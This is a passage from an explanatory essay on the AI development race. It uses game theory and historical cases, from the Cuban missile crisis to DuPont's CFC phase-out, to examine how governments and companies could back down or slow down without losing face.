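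In this case a face-saving way to retreat could end the race, because removing the penalty for backing down restores the assurance game. It would not help in the first table, where a country gains 14 by accelerating while its rival holds back, even if nobody has promised anything. Those countries need verification, so each can see whether the other is cheating, and a penalty for cheating large enough to remove the gain. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, that penalty would have to exceed 28.

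An assurance game also needs verification, but mainly to reassure the players. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In one model, two companies' progress raises the chance of a disaster that ends all profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 2% if its rival stood still, but carries a 3% chance of disaster. The company would stop at that point if its rival had stopped. If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster, because whoever stops first loses ground before the other finds out. Faster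 detection isn't always better, since it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. In the model, though, stopping is permanent. A company that can restart risks less by stopping first, which makes short pauses like Anthropic's easier to try.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even when they would otherwise have stopped together. Words can therefore also keep a race going when no audience would punish a retreat, because an official who insists that his country can't pause may convince the other side that he means it.

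### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about how competitors behave.

| | Fear of audiences | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for a joint slowdown | Few, because asking already looks like retreat | Anyone, but they resist enforcement | Those who think the risk is high, and they welcome enforcement |
| How quickly actors drop positions | Slowly, and only with a good excuse | As soon as the position becomes costly | As soon as rivals' conduct changes |
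| Conduct in private | More cautious than public talk | Less cautious than public talk | Close to public talk, and dependent on rivals |

The September appeals suggest that the companies, at least, don't keep racing out of fear of audiences, because rival leaders quickly and publicly endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. But a slowdown that everyone joins doesn't change who is ahead, so a company can ask for one without giving up its promise to lead. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita saying that companies may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That fits either game. The companies' attitude to enforcement would show which game they are playing, but OpenAI has both supported and opposed mandatory rules.

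The Trump administration refused to slow down, which fits fear of audiences but also fits officials who simply want to race.

Companies and governments have dropped positions quickly. OpenAI cut its spending total within about four months, and Washington reversed its ban on selling one chip to China within three months. Neither behaved as if it feared its audience. But these may have been the easiest positions to drop, and Trump has not dropped his promise to win.

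Private conduct would be the best evidence, but little of it is public. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would never hold back alone, yet OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. These small steps fit an assurance game in which each company tests how much it can safely give up, though a company might also hold back to impress regulators. For governments, Bessent's reported private alarm is weak evidence that fear of audiences keeps them going, but the alarm was about slow policymaking, and he may never have wanted slower AI.

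### Would a rival believe a slowdown?

In an assurance game, each side has to believe that the other is slowing down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, which is how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first to prevent it. The paper is about the use of AI rather than the pace of its development, but several of the obstacles are the same.

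A public promise convinces a rival only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking it. If dominance is worth 1,000 to such a government and the audience cost is 15, it will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, and break it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other countries might no longer have the power to punish the government that broke its promise. A promise to slow down has the same weakness, because a government that expected to win by cheating would care little about being called a liar.

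Sinking costs doesn't help either, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from being left alone and would spend money to look peaceful. A government planning to cheat on a slowdown could close a well-known data centre and carry on in a hidden one. Ruling this out might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Even an honest promise may not last, because leaders change their minds and leave office.

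Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, where the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and that losing the chips might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, even if it would hurt now. But a rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether the United States wants it, needs much less reassurance than one that is certain of both.

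A promise to slow down is easier to make believable than a promise not to dominate, because a country that catches its rival cheating can speed up again, provided it catches the cheating early enough. Tan argues that inspections would calm the early stages of a race but could set off a sprint at the end, when a country that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. He proposes combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the winnings for whoever comes second. With the numbers used above, that share would have to be about 48%, and the loser would have to trust the winner to hand it over.

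## Ways of backing down that change what the audience sees

A leader who stays in a contest only for fear of the penalty for leaving needs an off-ramp, a way out of a public position that lowers that penalty. In the earlier example, a government would lose 20 by settling, 30 by carrying on and another 15 for breaking its promise never to settle. An off-ramp would only have to reduce that penalty from 15 to below 10 to make settling the better choice.

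Leaders who backed down have changed what the audience saw by hiding the concession, wording it so that each side could read it differently, giving a new reason for it, or changing what counted as success. The evidence comes from survey experiments and diplomacy. The best-known cases are crises that ended well, so they probably make these methods look more reliable than they are.

### Keeping the concession secret

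*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which the government making a threat and the government receiving it both have audiences at home. A private threat is less believable than a public one, but it is easier for the other leader to obey because their public does not know about it.

Suppose the threatened government would lose 20 by giving way in private, 35 by giving way in public and 50 in a war, and would lose nothing by ignoring a bluff. It gives way to a public threat if it thinks the chance of war is above 35/50, or 70%, and to a private threat if it thinks the chance is above 20/50, or 40%. A private threat that it half believes therefore works as well as a public one that it believes completely. If it would lose only 30 in a war, no public threat would work, but a private one still could.

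Kurizaki's example is the dispute over the Alaska-Canada boundary. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he would draw the line himself if a joint tribunal failed to agree. The British member of the tribunal sided with the Americans. The Canadians were furious, but the British government could present the result as a legal judgment. It is unclear whether the threat or the strength of the American case persuaded the British judge.

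Researchers disagree about how believable private threats are. In the survey experiment *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), Americans thought a country more willing to fight after either a private or a public threat, and slightly more so after a public one. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min, in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents on the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 and found that private statements changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did. Survey participants read one clear threat, whereas officials hear hundreds of public statements, many meant for someone else.

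In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy kept a concession secret. He had publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. On 27 October 1962, Khrushchev publicly asked him to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Kennedy was willing, but not through an open agreement that the public and America's allies would see as a concession to blackmail.

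That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962) reported the offer to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. The United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba. The president also saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey, but he would need four or five months and could say nothing about it publicly. NATO had formally approved the missiles, and Robert Kennedy said that announcing their removal now would tear the alliance apart. Only two or three other people in Washington knew of the offer.

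Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, and then sent a private letter recording the agreement about Turkey. Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, quotes him as saying that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career". The Soviets had only Kennedy's word, but they would be able to see whether the Jupiters left. The US Air Force began dismantling them the following April without knowing about the deal. National Security Archive (2023) published its plans for the operation.

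Khrushchev could also have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing the promise. Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) that this risk makes secret concessions believable, because a leader who offers something the public would hate gives the other side a way to damage them seriously.

Kennedy got the missiles out of Cuba, gave up the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and the option of invading, and his approval rating rose from about 61% to 74%. Khrushchev could not publicly reveal the Jupiter concession, so he appeared simply to have lost. When Soviet officials removed him two years later, Cuba was among their complaints.

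Keeping the secret required a good deal of lying. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Kennedy told his predecessors Eisenhower and Truman that he had rejected a deal over Turkey. He then secretly edited a magazine article by two friends, which made famous the remark by Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and "the other fellow just blinked". Kennedy himself added the line accusing Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because he had favoured trading bases. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, cut the passages about the trade. Former officials admitted to the trade only in the late 1980s.

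For 25 years, people therefore learned from the crisis that firmness had made the Soviets back down. A popular version, the "Trollope ploy", held that Kennedy had accepted a milder letter from Khrushchev and ignored the demand about Turkey. According to an article on the History News Network, the White House tapes prove that this story was invented to conceal the real agreement. Kennedy apparently never told his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, about the promise, so Johnson later decided to escalate the war in Vietnam without knowing that Kennedy had combined his threat with a trade. Nobody can say how much the false lesson affected that decision.

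Secrecy can also make an agreement harder to approve. According to an event report from Tufts University, private talks help negotiators explore concessions, but if the secrecy lasts too long, people at home may feel blindsided by the deal, and opponents can leak true or false details to disrupt it.

A secret slowdown in AI would be hard to arrange, because hundreds of a company's staff would notice if training stopped, and a rival would want proof that it had. Governments could more easily hide what they had traded for a slowdown. For example, Washington could privately promise to relax some limit on chip sales a few months after Beijing accepted inspections. American officials could then say that firmness had won the inspections, and later governments might again wrongly conclude that firmness alone had worked.

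### Wording that each side can read its own way

An ambiguous settlement lets each audience believe that its own leader did not retreat. If half of the people who would have punished the leader believe this, and the penalty shrinks in proportion, it falls from 15 to 7.5 in the example, and the government settles.

Supporters are often willing to accept that reading. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), found in survey experiments that vague positions did not put American voters off and sometimes attracted them. Voters tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party. The experiments tested election promises, not retreats, so supporters may be less generous to a leader who signs an ambiguous text while opponents point out the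 unflattering reading.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. China held the plane's 24 crew members, demanded a full apology and called for an end to the flights. The Bush administration demanded the crew back and said it had nothing to apologise for. Both governments took these positions in public, and both had domestic critics ready to accuse them of weakness.

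Ten days after the collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, ended the standoff with a letter to the Chinese foreign minister. He wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and for the plane entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance. He did not apologise for the flight or accept blame for the collision. In English, "sorry" can express regret without admitting fault. Chinese state media used the phrase *shenbiao qianyi*, a formal expression of deep apology or regret, and told the public that the United States had apologised, while Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told Americans that it had not.

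China released the crew without getting an admission of fault or an end to the flights, which resumed in May. The United States had expressed more sorrow than it first intended, and it got its plane back in pieces that July. Two prominent conservative writers called the outcome a national humiliation, but Bush's approval rating stayed at around 60%. Some Chinese nationalists complained online that their government had been weak, but President Jiang Zemin suffered no visible harm. His government controlled the newspapers and had kept protesters off the streets, so it had more ways than Bush to make its interpretation prevail.

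The letter did not settle who had caused the collision or whether the United States had a right to fly there. In 2014 a Chinese fighter again flew dangerously close to an American surveillance plane east of Hainan. Ambiguity worked well in 2001 because both governments mainly needed a single event, the release of the crew, and nobody had to keep interpreting the letter afterwards.

The United States and China would have to interpret an agreement to slow AI for years. If both agreed to "responsible development" but understood it differently, each would soon see what looked like cheating by the other. In an assurance game, that suspicion could be enough to restart the race. Leaders could still be vague about who had asked for the agreement or who had conceded more, as long as the limits themselves were precise.

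### A new reason, or a smaller step

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), asked Americans to judge a president who threatened to use force and then backed down. Some participants read that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Of these, 39% approved, compared with 33% for a president who had stayed out from the start. The difference could be due to chance, but these participants did not penalize the president for backing down.

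Levy and colleagues used similar wording and found a larger effect. When a president backed out of a threat, citing new information raised approval from 29% to 65%, 14 points higher than for a president who had promised to stay out and did so. Participants apparently liked a leader who was ready to fight but prudent enough to change course. A follow-up survey tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, and the intelligence had a slightly larger effect.

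A leader can also replace the threatened action with a milder one. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, noted that most experiments had compared carrying out a threat with doing nothing, whereas leaders often do something in between, such as imposing sanctions after threatening military force. In Lin-Greenberg's experiment, leaders who threatened an invasion but then used air strikes or sanctions instead lost less approval than those who did nothing. But even when a leader's only purpose is to avoid looking weak, sanctions hurt the country that imposes them and air strikes kill people.

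In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev combined a new reason with a smaller step. At a summit in Reykjavik the previous October, he and President Reagan had nearly agreed on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that Reagan confine work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev said publicly afterwards that the Soviet proposals were a single package. On 28 February 1987 he took medium-range missiles out of the package and offered a separate treaty on them, which he and Reagan signed that December. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

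Reagan had not given up his shield, but the Soviet view of it had changed. Scientists had been telling Gorbachev that it probably would not work and that the Soviet Union could overcome it cheaply. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, made a similar argument at a forum in Moscow two weeks before the announcement and called for separating the issues. Sakharov was more convincing than a government official, whose argument could have looked like an excuse.

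Gorbachev also retreated only partway. He kept demanding limits on missile defence in return for cuts in long-range missiles, and his government did not drop that condition until 1989. Anyone who accused him of abandoning the Soviet position in 1987 therefore had to explain why he was still defending most of it.

Some Soviet generals resented the unequal numbers, and especially the loss of the Oka, a new missile whose range they thought was too short for it to be included. They could do little about it, and in May 1987 Gorbachev replaced his defence minister after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, but by then they had much larger grievances, including the approaching break-up of the Soviet Union.

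The retreat weakened Gorbachev's bargaining position. Reagan had refused to move and got the treaty anyway, so the United States had less reason to compromise on missile defence in later talks. A leader who gives a new reason for backing down may also be asked why they did not know it earlier. AI companies are badly placed to answer, because they run most of the tests that would supply the new information. A warning from an outside evaluator, or from a known critic as in Sakharov's case, would probably protect a company better than its own announcement.

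### Changing what counts as winning

In the 1960s the French psychologist Gérard Lemaine had groups of children at a summer camp compete to build the best hut, but gave one group poorer materials. These children could not win the contest as it stood, so they laid out a garden around their hut and argued with the other group and the judges that the garden should count. To save face, they had to get other people to accept the new rules.

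A rival government can make it easier for a leader to back down from a public stand. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, studied several ways to do this. The rival can make a counterthreat, which gives the leader a new danger to point to. It can offer reassurance that it will not exploit a concession. Or it can frame the dispute in terms of shared norms, so that giving way looks like doing the right thing. In Quek's experiments, these strategies reduced both public disapproval and the perceived damage to the country's reputation.

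Leaders can also appeal to norms when addressing their own publics. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed Chinese citizens about a hypothetical crisis over disputed islands. The government lost less approval for backing down when it appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation. A Chinese leader who accepted limits on AI could make the same appeal.

The Soviet Union changed the contest after losing the race to the Moon. In August 1964 its leaders secretly approved a plan to land a cosmonaut there, three years after Kennedy had publicly promised an American landing before the end of the decade. Their giant N1 rocket failed on its first two launches, the second less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Soviet officials then denied that they had been racing and said that robots and space stations were a better way to explore space. They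 could point to a Soviet probe that brought back lunar soil in 1970 and the first space station, which went into orbit in 1971.

Many people believed the Soviet denials. John Logsdon and Alain Dupas, in *Was the Race to the Moon Real?* (1994), recall the American newsreader Walter Cronkite telling viewers on the fifth anniversary of the Moon landing that the Russians had never been in the race. The truth came out in 1989, when a Soviet newspaper described the lunar programme and American engineers visiting Moscow saw the unused lander.

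Soviet leaders could deny having raced to the Moon because they had never announced a date or even admitted to the project. Since they had staked almost nothing in public, they gave up the landing without suffering politically, although the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, lost his job in 1974. But they had to conceal the project for two decades, and the United States kept all the prestige of having won. OpenAI and the Trump administration could hardly claim that they had never been competing. The Chinese government could do so more plausibly, since its published plans do not commit it to building AGI first.

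Kennedy, who had set a famous public deadline, tried to change the same contest from the opposite position. On 20 September 1963 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union might go to the Moon together, and asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition. The programme was expensive and its critics were growing louder. If the landing became a joint goal, reaching the Moon late would no longer mean that America had lost.

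Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was looking for a way out of the Moon race when he proposed a joint landing with the Soviet Union. He had privately suggested a joint flight to Khrushchev in 1961, within days of announcing the deadline, and he assured a worried congressman that the offer required a strong American programme. Although he never withdrew the deadline, Congress rebuked him by forbidding NASA to spend money on a joint landing without its consent. Khrushchev did not accept the offer, Kennedy died two months after making it, and Johnson kept to the original goal.

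Kennedy told Americans in 1961 that the contest in space would influence people around the world who were choosing between freedom and tyranny. That made it difficult to tell them two years later, when he proposed a joint moon expedition with the Soviet Union, that the contest did not need a winner. Officials who have said that losing the AI race to China would be catastrophic would have the same trouble proposing a joint project, unless Beijing accepted quickly enough to make the offer look like a success.

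### A way out that came too late

In July 1914 Germany's "Halt in Belgrade" proposal offered Austria-Hungary a smaller step to take and a new way to define success. A Bosnian Serb had assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne in June, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept all of its harsh demands. Serbia accepted most of them. When the German emperor, Wilhelm II, read the reply on the morning of 28 July, he decided that Austria had won a great moral victory and no longer had any reason for war. He suggested that the Austrian army occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital just across the border, and stop there until Serbia had carried out its promises.

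Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. Wilhelm's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not send the proposal to Vienna until that night. He left out the emperor's view that there was no longer any reason for war, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, suggested a similar halt on 29 July. Bethmann pressed the idea seriously only in the early hours of 30 July, after Grey had warned that Britain might join a wider war. Later that day the head of the German army, Helmuth von Moltke, undercut him by urging Vienna to mobilise against Russia.

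By then, military timetables left little room for a halt. Austria's army would not be ready to invade for about two weeks, so it could not quickly take Belgrade and stop. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so its generals thought every day of negotiation made their position worse. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

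An earlier proposal might not have worked either. Austrian ministers had written their demands expecting Serbia to refuse, because they wanted a war that would end its challenge to their empire. They thought Serbia had backed down in earlier crises without changing its behaviour, and that occupying one city would bring another temporary success. They had taken a public stand, but a lower penalty for abandoning it would not have changed their minds. The proposal might have helped Germany, whose emperor and, belatedly, chancellor wanted to avoid a general war, but Germany could use it only if Austria did.

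No leader backed down in July 1914, so none suffered for doing so. Bethmann lost his office in 1917, and by the end of 1918 Wilhelm had abdicated and the Austro-Hungarian empire had ceased to exist.

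## Ways of backing down that share or shift responsibility

Secrecy, ambiguous wording and new definitions of success change how an audience sees a retreat. A leader can also retreat openly while someone else shares the responsibility. A rival can pull back at the same time, a court or mediator can recommend the retreat, an earlier promise can require it, or a successor can carry it out.

### Small steps that invite an answer

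In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, invites the other to respond however it likes, and carries out the concession on schedule without waiting for a promise. If the other side responds, the next concession is larger. If it takes advantage, the first side reverses the step. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

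The assurance game described earlier, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, shows why small steps can help. With *c* at 40, a country that holds back gains 16 if its rival does the same and loses 24 if the rival races. If it thinks the rival has a 40% chance of holding back, full restraint has an expected value of 0.4 × 16 − 0.6 × 24 = −8. If it tries a tenth of the restraint first, it loses 0.8 on average, but if the rival holds back in return, it can go ahead with the other nine-tenths and gain 14.4. The whole plan has an expected value of 0.4 × 14.4 − 0.8, or about 5.

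This calculation assumes that a rival who reciprocates the small step will also reciprocate the large one. But a rival could cooperate while little is at stake and cheat later. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing even if the other holds back, small steps work only if each side fears that cheating on one step would prevent the next.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from laboratory games. Svenn Lindskold reviewed these games in 1978 and found support for several parts of Osgood's plan, such as announcing a cooperative move before making it. The players were mostly students with little to lose, so nuclear diplomacy is a more demanding test.

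In March 1958, four years before Osgood's book and just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin. Britain made the same offer. The Soviets tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well. All three countries stopped without a signed agreement or inspectors to check for underground tests.

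The moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, though he promised to give notice before testing. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Khrushchev blamed the French tests and the tension over Berlin when he resumed testing on 1 September 1961. As the Hoover Institution notes, the new series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at more than 50 megatons. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet tests began.

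Khrushchev had promised not to be the first of the three powers to resume nuclear testing, but he suffered few consequences for breaking his word. Leaders of non-aligned countries were meeting in Belgrade that week, and most of them avoided condemning him. The United States had not prepared a large test series and could not begin atmospheric testing until the following April. In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

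In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Instruments in other countries could detect atmospheric tests from thousands of kilometres away, so he could check whether Moscow had responded in kind without Soviet permission, and he could resume testing if it had not.

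Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the government stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. Ten days later the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard website on relations with Russia, each side announced cuts in military spending and in production of material for nuclear weapons in the following months, without negotiating the details.

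The Belfer Center says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the sequence matches it closely. But the speech may not have caused the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. He had rejected an almost identical ban in August 1962, when the Americans and British proposed it without a conciliatory gesture. Kennedy's gesture, or events in the ten months before it, may have changed his mind.

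The treaty also required little of either side. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections were needed to police underground tests, so the treaty did not ban them. Kennedy won over his generals by promising an energetic underground testing programme, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

### An outside authority

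Governments sometimes ask a court or mediator to decide a dispute that they could have settled themselves. *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (Allee and Huth 2006) argues that they do this for political cover, because a leader who expects voters to punish a negotiated concession can defend the same concession more easily when a ruling requires it. As this argument predicts, Allee and Huth found that leaders in territorial disputes were more likely to choose a legal settlement if they faced a strong domestic opposition or if their public cared a great deal about the territory. Their companion article, *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006), notes that governments settled dozens of such disputes this way in the twentieth century.

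These records show who goes to court, but not whether voters are more forgiving of those who do. Nguyen Cao tested this in *To war or not to war* (2025) with 1,905 Japanese adults. They read that China had occupied one of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu, and that their government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. The table shows how many approved for each reason the government gave.

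| Reason for backing down | Approval |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| China threatened economic sanctions | 22% |
| Japan would ask the United Nations to mediate | 35% |
| China threatened war | 36% |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | 38% |
| Japan would take China to an international court | 42% |

Going to court doubled the government's approval, but most people still did not approve. Nguyen Cao suggests that respondents expected Japan to win, so they may have been approving of a lawsuit rather than a concession. No respondents read that Japan had lost the case, which is when a leader would need the court to justify conceding.

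An earlier experiment about the same islands, by Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago, used a milder crisis in which Japan had lost no territory. About 45% approved of backing down without a reason, and about 60% approved with UN mediation. UN involvement added 14 or 15 points in both experiments, although approval without it was very different. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) also found that strategies that protected a leader at home generally did nothing for the country's reputation abroad.

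Chinese respondents reacted to the United Nations in much the same way. Besides the appeal to China's peaceful identity, Quek and Johnston tested four ways of backing down in a crisis with Japan. Accepting UN mediation, citing the cost of conflict to China's development and promising economic sanctions instead of force each raised approval of the leader above the baseline for backing down without giving a reason. Backing down in the face of American military threats lowered approval below that baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks.

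Other surveys, none of which asked about AI, also suggest that Beijing could accept limits more easily from the United Nations, or in exchange for something, than under American pressure. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) reports that in 2013, over 61% of respondents in five Chinese cities accepted UN arbitration of island disputes and over 57% accepted a negotiated compromise. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States* (2026) surveyed 2,506 people and found that they preferred making sacrifices in a new trade war to capitulating. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), part of the same research project, found that more people supported than opposed negotiating over claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines cut back its military cooperation with the United States.

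Willingness expressed in a survey does not bind a government. In 2013 the Philippines took its dispute with China to an international tribunal without Chinese consent. China refused to take part and rejected the tribunal's 2016 ruling against it. An authority that only one side accepts gives the other side's leaders no political cover for backing down.

Even an authority that both sides have accepted can fail to settle a dispute. In 1971, Argentina and Chile agreed to arbitration under the British Crown over Picton, Lennox and Nueva, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. Five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case and gave all three islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina's military government, which also had a territorial dispute with Britain over the Falkland Islands, declared the award void in January 1978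 and prepared to invade that December.

Pope John Paul II then offered to mediate and sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè to both capitals. Most people in both countries were Catholic, so Argentina's generals, who would have looked weak giving way to Chile, could call off an invasion at the pope's request. In January 1979 the two governments formally asked him to mediate and promised not to use force, and neither had to concede the islands to do so.

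Settling the dispute took much longer. In December 1980 the pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina's generals did not. They lost the Falklands War in 1982 and gave up power the next year. Their elected successor, Raúl Alfonsín, put a revised settlement to a referendum in November 1984, and about 80% voted for it. Chile got the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed waters. Argentina's Senate approved the treaty by a single vote, despite the pope's mediation and the referendum result.

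The pope's involvement probably prevented a war in 1978, but Argentina conceded only after a new government replaced the one that had rejected the award. Alfonsín could cite a papal proposal, had no record of refusing it, and held a vote that gave the public a share in the decision. It is hard to say whether any one of these would have been enough alone.

### Promising in advance to stop

An actor can prepare its retreat years ahead by saying what evidence would change its mind. If that evidence arrives, the actor keeps its promise by stopping. In 1974, for example, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making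 them if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It repeated the promise in a newspaper advertisement in 1975.

The pledge helped DuPont keep selling CFCs, because the company could answer calls for a ban by saying that it would act when the science was clear. For the next decade it argued that the science was still unclear. It largely stopped work on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits the following year, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

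In February 1988 three US senators wrote to DuPont, quoted the old promise and asked the company to keep it. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-organised panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the loss over Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

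Heckert had reversed himself within three weeks, but he could present the decision as keeping a 14-year-old promise. The senators could not have used a vague statement of concern for the environment in the same way. But the pledge had little effect until people outside the company judged the evidence. While DuPont was deciding what counted as credible evidence, it always found the evidence insufficient. An AI company that runs its own tests has a similar reason to decide that its models fall just short of a danger threshold.

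Besides the panel, DuPont's commercial incentives had changed. CFCs earned DuPont about $600 million a year, only around 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation had become commercially attractive to DuPont because customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs remained legal.

The two explanations can fit together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that at first, while the science was disputed, DuPont would have lost 40 by stopping and 5 from criticism by refusing. The scientific report raises the loss from refusing to 15, and the substitutes cut the loss from stopping to 10. Either change alone leaves refusing the better choice, since 15 is less than 40 and 5 is less than 10. DuPont does better by stopping only when both changes happen.

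A contingent pledge therefore offers the best way out when the condition is precise, an independent party judges whether it has been met, and the company has another business to move into. AI companies have written conditional clauses too, but most loosen safeguards if rivals are careless, whereas DuPont's condition concerned the harm itself.

### A different decision-maker

People who did not start a project should find it easier to stop, because stopping does not mean admitting their own mistake. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), Sarah Croco similarly argues that voters punish a leader for a bad outcome in war mainly when the leader shares responsibility for the war, so a successor who had no part in starting it can withdraw with less risk of punishment.

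Replacing people is drastic, and psychologists have looked for ways to let the original decision-maker stop. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques and found that three worked best. One was to make failure less threatening to the person in charge. Another was to set minimum targets in advance and change policy if the project missed them, which is a contingent pledge inside an organisation. The third was to lead people to expect that they would be judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

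Later research has weakened some of this advice. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that in 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the result about judging the process, although they kept their materials as close as possible to the original. Kenneth Dunegan tested two of Staw and Ross's recommendations in a working organisation instead of on students. He found no support for reducing the threat of failure, but conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the original decision-maker.

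The audience's reaction also depends on who the new decision-maker is. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so when he went to Beijing in 1972, few Americans suspected him of being soft on it. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) with survey experiments on Americans. They described presidents who were either hawks or doves and who either did or did not seek better relations with an enemy. Hawks had an advantage at home when they sought reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in the policy if a hawk pursued it, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

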